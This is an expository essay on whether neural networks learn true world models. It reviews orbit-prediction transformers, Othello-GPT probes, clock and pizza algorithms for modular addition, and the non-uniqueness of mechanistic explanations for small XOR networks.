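Many predictors learn from a system that nobody disturbs, and the classic example is planetary orbits. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler modeled each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived these orbits from a force between the Sun and the planet, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

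Both models predict the same positions for an undisturbed planet, but they can differ under an intervention. If a star suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would already be moving just fast enough to escape the weaker pull, so by Newton's laws it would leave and never return. A predictor that only extends the curve through the planet's past positions would still predict a circular orbit.

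In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the network design behind large language models, on 10 million simulated sequences. Each sequence lists the x and y coordinates of a star and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months, and the network learns to predict the next entry. The simulation ignores the planets' pull on one another, and the sequences contain no masses, velocities or forces.

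The transformer's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A high R² is easy to get here because planets usually move little between observations. Repeating a planet's last position would score about 0.998, measured against a baseline that always guesses the orbit's average position. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position when predicting the next step, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

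### The inductive bias probe

An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when limited data would allow several. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned a world model should generalise in line with it when learning something new. Their inductive bias probe tests this using only the network's outputs after some further training, known as fine-tuning, whereas a linear probe reads the network's internal activity.

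Their simplest test case is a line with up to five positions, which Vafa compares, in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, to a row of lily pads with a jumping frog. The frog starts on the first pad, and at each step it moves left, moves right or stays. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave it on the second pad, so they lead to the same state. The probe then works as follows:

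1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 sequences, each labelled according to its state.
3. Record the labels that the network predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat this 100 times, each time with new labels and a fresh copy of the original network.
5. Check whether sequences with the same state tend to get the same prediction, and whether sequences with different states tend to get different ones.

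The last step produces two scores:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores, R-IB and D-IB, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Both are needed because a network that gave every sequence the same label would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. The probe does not measure accuracy, because states outside the sample have no single correct label.

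For orbits, the state is six numbers, made up of the planet's position and velocity relative to the star (two coordinates each) and the two masses. The labels are random linear functions of these numbers. The oracle used for comparison is a simple model that receives the true state and learns from the same labels. If the transformer generalised from Newton's state, it would make similar predictions wherever the oracle does. Instead, it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

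No network could have passed this test completely, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit and so is almost impossible to infer from its positions. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, both of which visibly move, and gave it two labelled points from each orbit it had to complete. The transformer's bias towards the Newtonian state was still weak.

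### Force predictions that follow no law

Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the original transformer to predict the force on a planet. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model predicted the rest poorly.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of systems, calling each sample a galaxy, and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not include distance. When an oracle with access to the true state made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

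Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each of five galaxies. Their results are better evidence that it lacked the correct law than that it had five wrong ones. Each galaxy was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If those predictions follow no short formula, the search for a formula may settle on a different poor fit each time. The oracle also had an advantage because it received the masses and velocities, which the transformer had to infer.

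Another reason for caution is that a system can state a law and still fail to apply it to a new task, as a smaller experiment with three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) suggests. Each model received the planet's full path and the strength of the force at 10 of 450 points, and had to estimate the force at the others. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the estimates were poor, although all three models can state Newton's law when asked.

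### Legal moves in Othello

The lily-pad networks almost always predicted a legal move, but their bias towards the true position weakened as the number of pads increased. With five pads, the transformer had an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68. An LSTM, an older design that carries memory from step to step, did better, with 0.78 and 0.92. This may be because a transformer can look back at all earlier moves at every step, so it has less need to track the position.

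In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, flipping any line of the opponent's discs they trap. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on 20 million games, each recorded only as a list of the squares played. In the paper's detailed results, the networks' top predictions were legal moves at least 99% of the time, though the main text gives about 90%.

Yet the transformer had an R-IB of only 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62 for the state of the board. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tasks. By these measures, training on millions of games did not give the network any bias towards the state of the board.

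Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards that have the same legal moves. Boards that differ in many squares can have the same legal moves, and a network that predicts only the next move can treat them alike. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. Networks fine-tuned to reproduce the board also often got squares wrong without changing the legal moves.

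The difference between 0.46 and 0.63 could have another cause, because boards that allow the same moves may also be similar in other ways. On the five lily pads, for example, the three middle pads allow the same moves, but they are also closer together, at 1.3 steps apart on average compared with 2.3 for all other pairs. A network that merely confused nearby pads would produce the same pattern.

The original training did help with less arbitrary questions about the board. When fine-tuned to judge whether black or white had more discs, the transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. That gap would be hard to explain if the trained network contained no usable information about the board.

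### Reading the board from internal activity

In earlier experiments, from 2023, researchers trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT solely to predict legal moves in Othello. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the researchers could then use probes to read the full board state from the network's internal activity. When they edited the board state encoded there, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

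Those probes were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board themselves from simpler information. Later work showed that linear probes can recover the board if they classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

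A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated that one could predict 80% of squares correctly by knowing who placed each disc and ignoring every flip. The linear probe for black and white scored only 74%, so its result is no evidence that the network tracks flips. But the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, against a baseline of 81%, which is strong evidence that it does.

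*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes from the probes and edits that Othello-GPT has a systematic understanding of the game. This conclusion and the weak inductive bias that Vafa and colleagues found can both be true, because a probe for the board ignores everything else in the network's activity, whereas fine-tuning can use any of it. The Othello tasks used openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders, some of which lead to the same board. If a network represents both the board and the order of the moves, fine-tuning on 100 random labels may link the labels to the order. The network would then get a low R-IB even though a probe could read the board perfectly.

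Vafa and colleagues object that if several descriptions of the state can be read from a network's activity, a probe cannot show which one the network uses, and that the mechanism itself may have several valid explanations. The edits partly address this objection by showing that Othello-GPT uses the board to choose its next move, but they do not show that it would use the board to learn something new.

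### Reading force from an unchanged network

In the orbit experiment, too, fine-tuning might have damaged a representation of force that the transformer already had. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, but left the trained transformer unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activity. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. The correlation was 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates and 0.05 for a fully fine-tuned network.

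Fine-tuning also made speed and distance harder to decode from the network's deeper layers, but not mass. The fine-tuned network's force estimates for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if the Sun repelled the planet. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network had encoded the physics and that fine-tuning overwrote it.

This is good evidence that a network can contain the relevant information and still do poorly after fine-tuning. But the comparison was uneven, because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, while the probe was trained on systems with a range of masses. The use of a single stellar mass also cannot explain the nonsensical formulas that Vafa and colleagues found, because the stars in their 10,000 systems varied in mass.

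The probe also did not fully recover Newton's law. The formula that best fit its estimates was 0.1/r², which includes neither mass, plus a residual made of sine functions. The correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the typical error was about 70% for Uranus.

A force reading is also weaker evidence of Newtonian mechanics than it might appear. Around a given star, the force per unit of the planet's mass depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as input. A network that computed distance for some other purpose could therefore contain most of the information needed to decode the force. The Othello researchers ruled out a similar possibility by editing the internal board, but Internò and colleagues report no test in which they changed the represented force and checked whether the predicted orbit also changed.

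### Changing the coordinates and the context

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the original transformer received coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word in a vocabulary. The network initially represents each token with random numbers, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than distant ones. It has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

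The published network learned the map of space only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read each bin's true coordinate from its code, they got an R² of 0.86, and points on a circle came out as four blurred clouds, one for each quarter. A network without an accurate map of space can hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on their square.

Using fewer bins improves the map, and using continuous coordinates removes the need to learn one. Vafa and colleagues had found that continuous coordinates worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that small errors build up quickly when a network using continuous coordinates predicts many steps from its own output, but that adding random noise to the positions during training largely prevents this. With the noise tuned, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of training data.

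Even then, Newton's mechanics did not emerge by default. What the network represented depended on its context length, the number of past positions it could use. The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from its activity.

| Context length | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

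Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. With two positions, a network can estimate the planet's position and velocity, then use the force to calculate its next position. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve.

The network with the longer context predicts better over many steps, so the two are not equally accurate. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being more robust to noise. Choosing by predictions alone would therefore favour the Keplerian network over the more Newtonian one.

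Other networks also learn Keplerian regularities. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) trained a predictive model on simulated positions and velocities and found internal frequencies proportional to a to the power −1.4991, where a is half the length of the ellipse. Kepler's third law gives an exponent of −1.5. The law relates the size of an orbit to its period and does not involve force.

Changes other than a shorter context also help with forces. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and the long context but had a transformer predict each planet's movement relative to its star. They also trained it to predict how its own internal activity would change as the planet moved. Neither change uses information about forces.

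After fine-tuning on 25 force values per orbit, the network scored 0.54 for agreement between predicted and true force directions, compared with 0.34 for a plain transformer trained on the same orbits. A score of 1 means that the directions match, and 0 means that they are at right angles. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores were 0.41 and 0.27. These results come from a single pretraining run of each network, and 0.54 is still far from the score of 1 that Newton's law would give. The network that learned forces best was not the best at predicting orbits, as another version had less than half its squared error in position.

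### What a disturbed orbit would reveal

None of these readings shows what the networks would predict if someone interfered with a planet. If the star's mass is known, the planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse and the current position determine the force. The Newtonian and Keplerian networks can therefore hold the same information in different forms, as long as nothing disturbs the orbit.

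A push halfway along the orbit should make the two networks' predictions differ. The network with a context of two would need only two positions after the push to predict the orbit correctly again, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would mix positions from the old orbit with those from the new. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that represent forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

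Neither network could correctly predict the planet's motion after the star loses half its mass. Liu and colleagues gave every star in their data the same mass, so their Newtonian network only had to learn a fixed relation between position and force. If the masses varied, two positions would not be enough to predict even an undisturbed planet's orbit, because it takes at least three to work out the planet's acceleration and therefore the strength of the star's pull.

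## Two networks that add in different ways

The Newtonian and Keplerian networks predicted orbits by different calculations, but they were not equally accurate. Modular addition gives a cleaner comparison because networks can learn to answer every possible question correctly. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by n, written (a + b) mod n. On a clock face, where n = 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Most of the experiments use n = 59, which allows only 59² = 3,481 pairs of inputs.

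Networks that add in different ways differ in their internal mechanisms, but they do not hold incompatible causal models, because an addition table contains no causes. Still, if they compute the same answers in unrelated ways, an explanation of one network may be useless for understanding another. Many interpretability researchers hope that separately trained networks develop similar internal structures when they learn similar tasks, which is called the universality hypothesis.

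### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two algorithms for this task. Both start by placing each number on a circle, so that a becomes the point

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/n

The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers run round the circle in order, as on a clock face. With k = 17 and n = 59, each number lies 17 places further round than the one before.

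The clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of one point by those of the other:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The correct answer gets the highest possible score, 1.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at

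cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the midpoint almost gives the answer. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both come to 4, but the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, while the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8, on the opposite side. The algorithm therefore has to treat opposite directions alike, and an absolute value does this by discarding the sign. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, setting t = w(a + b)/2 recovers the cosine of the full angle, and a similar step recovers the sine. (Each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle, hence the name.) The scores are then approximately

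|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor distinguishes this formula from the clock's. It depends on the difference between the inputs, which doesn't affect their sum. If a = b, the factor is 1. If n = 59, the frequency is 1 and a − b = 29, the two points are almost opposite each other, and the factor is about 0.03. The correct answer still has the highest score, but every score is about a fortieth of its usual size. A clock and a pizza can therefore give the same answer to every problem but assign different probabilities to the candidates.

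A small factor makes errors more likely, because with one frequency the correct answer has only a narrow lead. In the clock algorithm, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours on the circle score 0.994, so a factor of 0.03 cuts the lead from 0.006 to less than 0.0002. Networks avoid this problem by using several frequencies at once. One of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks relied mainly on frequencies 17, 3 and 44, for which the factors at a difference of 29 are 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39. When the researchers restricted this network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33% and it failed completely at certain differences. A clock network's accuracy under the same restriction did not depend on the difference.

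### What determines which algorithm a network learns

A transformer's attention layer calculates weights that control how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. The weights depend on the input and multiply other parts of it, so attention gives a network a way to multiply. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of this ability their networks had by replacing the matrix of attention weights M with

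M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where every entry of J is 1 and α is the "attention rate". At α = 1 the transformer is an ordinary one. At α = 0 the weights are constant, and the attention layer can only add its inputs together.

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with attention rates from 0 to 1 and widths from 32 to 512, as well as networks with two to four layers. To classify the networks, they measured how much the correct answer's score depended on a − b, and whether small changes to the two inputs' representations affected the scores in the same way. Low attention rates mostly produced pizzas and high rates mostly produced clocks, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become clocks. The researchers suggest that extra width strengthens the other layers more than it strengthens attention.

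A single network can contain both algorithms if it uses some of its circles as clocks and others as pizzas. Zhong and colleagues infer that such hybrids exist from networks that fell between the two types, but they did not reverse-engineer one to confirm it. Many networks used neither algorithm. Among networks that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not fully explain.

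The pizza's trace can also disappear from the final scores. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, examined a network with constant attention, which should be a pizza. The clock formula explained 98% of the variation in its scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. The reason is that most neurons also carried a weak wave at twice their main frequency, which added a term proportional to

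−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

When the two points are nearly opposite, the pizza's factor is close to 0 but −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1, so the extra term supplies the missing signal. Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula fitted much better, at 99% against 75%, but only after they isolated one circle, which removes the doubled wave. Someone who looked only at the complete scores could have mistaken this pizza network for a clock network.

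Yip and colleagues also worked out how the network doubles the angle. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, φ, and adds a wave shifted by 2φ to the scores. The sum of the neurons' contributions approximates an integral over all directions, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The exact integral is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). In the main network studied, the approximation was off by 3% to 5%.

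### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose an hour on the clock leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The first remainder means the hour is 2, 5, 8 or 11, and the second means it is 3, 7 or 11, so it must be 11. Sets such as {2, 5, 8, 11}, whose members all leave the same remainder, are called cosets.

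This method works only when n splits into factors with no common divisor greater than 1, as 12 splits into 3 and 4. The number 59 is prime, so it has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. At frequency 17, for example, you move from one number to the next on the circle by adding 7, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 more than twice 59. The table shows the five numbers centred on 10 for each of the pizza network's three main frequencies.

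| Frequency | Step | Approximate coset around 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 55, 3, 10, 17, 24 |
| 3 | 20 | 29, 49, 10, 30, 50 |
| 44 | 4 | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 |

Only 10 appears in all three sets. A network does not literally intersect them. A typical neuron in its first layer adds a wave in a to a wave in b,

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

and so is most active when a is close to s and b is close to t on its circle. The sum must then be close to s + t, and the neuron raises the scores of answers in that region. Adding the scores from all the frequencies leaves the correct answer well ahead. With clock scores at frequencies 17, 3 and 44, it gets 3 points and its nearest rival gets 1.94, a lead about 190 times larger than a single frequency gives.

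McCracken and colleagues prove that a network needs few frequencies, even when n is large. If it picks m of them at random, the correct answer beats every rival by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, four frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer leads by more than a tenth of its score. If n is 100 times larger, eight are enough. The required number of frequencies and the largest number of factors the exact theorem could use both grow in proportion to log n.

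The evidence covers transformers with ordinary and constant attention, and simpler networks without attention, all with one to four layers. The number of frequencies they learned grew roughly as log n, for both prime and composite n. Across many training settings, McCracken and colleagues could also replace neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. The deeper layers of transformers needed waves in a + b as well as separate waves in a and b. For n = 66, which is composite, all the designs favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

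Unlike the other designs, a one-layer network without attention uses about n/2 frequencies, or 29 for n = 59, if each number has its own on/off input instead of a learned position. Adding a second layer or letting the network learn positions for the numbers reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

### Whether trained networks contain clocks at all

On the reply so far, clocks and pizzas are still different mechanisms at a lower level. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute even that in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's activity traces out over all pairs of inputs. In a true clock, the first layer after attention should receive points on a circle, one for each sum. In a pizza, it should receive midpoints, which fill a disc.

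Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc in both cases, including in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Hundreds of other networks showed the same pattern, and the researchers conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A network that receives a and b side by side, without first adding their representations, produces a four-dimensional shape, a torus. The disc is a flattened version of this torus, so they treat all the designs as variants of one solution.

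Some differences between the supposed clocks and pizzas remain. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures distinguishes them in every case, but the one based on small changes to the inputs still separates the two groups clearly. In networks with ordinary attention, the output of some neurons also includes a wave in a + b, which requires a multiplication. These networks seem to be mostly pizza with some multiplication added, so a pure clock may be an extreme that training approaches but doesn't reach.

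### The same dispute over permutations

Researchers have also disagreed about how networks combine permutations. Given two rearrangements of five objects, the network has to identify the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks represent each of the 120 rearrangements as a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) studied the same kind of network and concluded that it sorts rearrangements into cosets, such as the 24 that move the first object to third place.

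In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons combine. In their explanation, the matrices rearrange a small set of learned vectors, which produces both patterns. They tested it by turning each explanation into a proof of the network's minimum accuracy. A good explanation shows which inputs the network treats alike, so its proof should guarantee high accuracy with less computation than trying every input.

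For 100 networks, the coset explanation guaranteed an accuracy of 0%. The new explanation guaranteed about 50% on average, and checking it took a third of the time needed to try every input. The guarantee was near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for the others. Wu and colleagues say that they understand only about half of them. They also warn that a guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because the translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Experiments that alter a network's internal activity can instead make a wrong explanation look right. The ones that supported the coset explanation gave similar results on a network that Wu and colleagues knew it did not fit.

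McCracken and colleagues count the coset findings as support for universality, because exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones. They conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for every group multiplication task, a class with modular addition and permutations at its two extremes. They did not test the cases in between.

### Choosing a level of description

Whether two networks use the same mechanism depends on how much detail we compare. All accurate networks are the same if we compare only their answers, but almost no two are the same if we compare every weight. McCracken and colleagues refer to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical implementation of that algorithm. The clock and the pizza could be two algorithms or two implementations of the same one.

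Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, include the choice of level in their definition of sameness. They also give a test that scores how similar two networks are. It creates variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, then checks whether the network's internal activity resembles its own variants' activity more than the other network's. If it resembles both about equally, the score is close to 1.

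They tested it on six hand-built algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. Each algorithm had 100 networks, all at least 96% accurate. Different sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43, while sorting and counting algorithms had a similarity of 0.01. Two sorting algorithms can therefore differ at a fine level but be related at a coarser one. Anyone who uses one of these levels should be able to say what it predicts, but they don't have to decide which description is the true one.

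By that standard, the distinction between clock and pizza is useful. It predicts which pairs of inputs will have low scores, and where a network will fail when it loses all but one of its circles. The approximate Chinese Remainder account predicts neither, but it predicts how many frequencies a new network will learn and which ones it will favour when n has factors. These predictions are better evidence for the account than the fact that all the networks fit it. As McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof, any neuron that computes a wave satisfies their definition of an approximate coset, so a network built from waves would almost certainly fit.

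The shape of the waves can also vary. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructs three idealised networks, one from cosine waves, one from square waves and one from both. All three reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as the number of neurons grows without limit, but they separate the correct answer from random error to different degrees, which matters in a network of limited size. A description that mentions only frequencies would not distinguish the three networks.

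In a large language model, a coarse description can predict behaviour across tasks that look unrelated. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month is six months after August. Describing these neurons as a general addition circuit implies that the model should handle new sums of either kind, as long as it uses the circuit for them. Separate descriptions for months, weekdays and ordinary numbers would give no reason to expect this.

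## One small network with many valid explanations

Researchers who disagree about clocks and pizzas are comparing different networks, but a single network can also have several explanations, even when we know all its weights. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the algorithm its parts carry out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual standards lead to a single explanation, on networks small enough that they could search nearly all the candidates.

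Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

### Starting from the circuit or from the algorithm

One strategy starts from the network and looks for a circuit, a set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. The researcher removes everything else and measures the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree. If the error is zero, the researcher interprets the circuit by matching each neuron to a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A match is consistent if some threshold on the neuron's activity separates the cases where the gate outputs 1 from those where it outputs 0.

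The other strategy begins with a candidate algorithm, such as computing XOR by checking that "A or B" and "not both" are both true. The researcher looks for neurons that could carry each intermediate step and tests them with interchange interventions. In each one, the researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activity of the chosen neurons. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, the base, but replaces those neurons' activity with the recorded activity.

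Suppose the base is A=0, B=0 and the source is A=1, B=0. On the base, "A or B" is 0 and "not both" is 1, so the algorithm's output is 0. If "A or B" takes its value from the source instead, both steps are 1 and the output becomes 1. The network passes this test if its output also changes to 1 when the neuron assigned to "A or B" receives its activity from the source. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

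IIA = (pairs of base and source on which network and algorithm agree) / (all pairs)

Four possible inputs give 16 pairs for each intermediate step. The test is based on causal abstraction, in which a simple model explains a complicated system if interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for interpretability and notes that researchers have also applied it to brains and the weather.

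Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error in the XOR network. A diagram in their paper shows 25 exact interpretations of these circuits, but the text gives an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Their paper does not explain the difference. For the second strategy, they tried only two algorithms, "(A or B) and not both" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". Both fitted the network with an IIA of 1, through 159 different mappings in total.

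### How much the explanations differ

Many of these explanations are more alike than one might expect from the counts. For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. One of its neurons is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a high threshold, the neuron is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. With a low threshold, it is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. A description that gave the neuron three levels of activity would cover both readings.

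Other interpretations in the list differ only on combinations of gate values that never occur. For example, no input makes NOR 1 and NAND 0, so two gates in the next layer that differ only on this combination give the same value for every input. If we treat such gates as the same, the 24 interpretations reduce to six.

The algorithms overlap too. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted this second network. One was "(A or B) and not both", and another was "not (both or neither)". Swapping the labels 0 and 1 at each intermediate step is a harmless relabelling that turns one into the other. The other two formulas are also relabellings of each other, and they add a redundant step to the first pair.

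### Why interventions leave several explanations standing

Interchange interventions can create combinations that no input produces, so they can separate some gates that look identical in ordinary use. They still need not single out one algorithm. An invented network with the same layout as the XOR network shows why:

- In the first layer, u₁ is "A or B", u₂ is "not both" and u₃ is a copy of A.
- In the second layer, v₁ is 1 if u₁, u₂ and u₃ are all 1, and v₂ is 1 if u₁ and u₂ are 1 and u₃ is 0. The third neuron is idle.
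- The output is 1 if v₁ or v₂ is 1.

The algorithm "(A or B) and not both" passes every test in the first layer. When u₁ takes the value it has on a source input, the output is 1 exactly when that value and u₂ are both 1, because u₃ affects only whether v₁ or v₂ carries the result. The algorithm "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" also passes every test in the second layer, where v₁ is "A and not B" and v₂ is "B and not A".

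Each algorithm correctly describes one layer and leaves out the other. An IIA of 1 shows only that the chosen neurons affect the output in the way the algorithm requires. Someone who knew only the first algorithm would have no reason to expect that overwriting v₁ could change the answer.

### Larger networks and harder tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated their search on many networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These figures exclude networks for which the search found no explanation, and they undercount circuits because the search covered only those that omit more than 30% of the network.

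When the researchers trained networks of width three to compute several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then stopped changing significantly. But a larger network with a more realistic task, telling handwritten 0s from 1s, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

A language model has too many circuits to enumerate, but a researcher can test every part of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this in three models with one to two billion parameters. Each question required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked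 the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the correct one.

Testing all 4,096 subsets of each group showed that the full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer on their own. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases in which the model had been less confident, but only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence is tentative.

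Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that the choice of intervention can change the result. In a smaller model, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the preference for the correct capital city over a wrong one by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with values from questions about other capitals hardly changed the preference, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. The model's answer depended on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

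Some of this multiplicity comes from redundancy in the network itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that Llama-2 7B, another language model, has parallel pathways that each write the answer and can stand in for one another. A good explanation would include both pathways, so there is no need to choose between them. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analytic choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

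Under a strict enough criterion, a circuit can be unique. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads (the separate units of a transformer's attention layers) that carries the answer in a task about names. In each of five models that differed only in their random starting point, exactly one pair of heads was enough. GPT-2 small, which has the same design, needed three heads, although all six models were at least 98.9% accurate. When the researchers required a success rate above 95%, some of the five also needed three heads, so the explanation still depended on the threshold.

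### When the mapping can be arbitrarily complex

Networks often spread a variable across many neurons. Researchers therefore train a mapping between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables to make the interchange tests succeed as often as possible. They usually allow only linear mappings, which amount to rotating the coordinates of the activity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without some such limit and under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, with an IIA of 1, so the test can't distinguish between those algorithms. The two strongest assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, and that for every output, each layer has some activity that would produce it.

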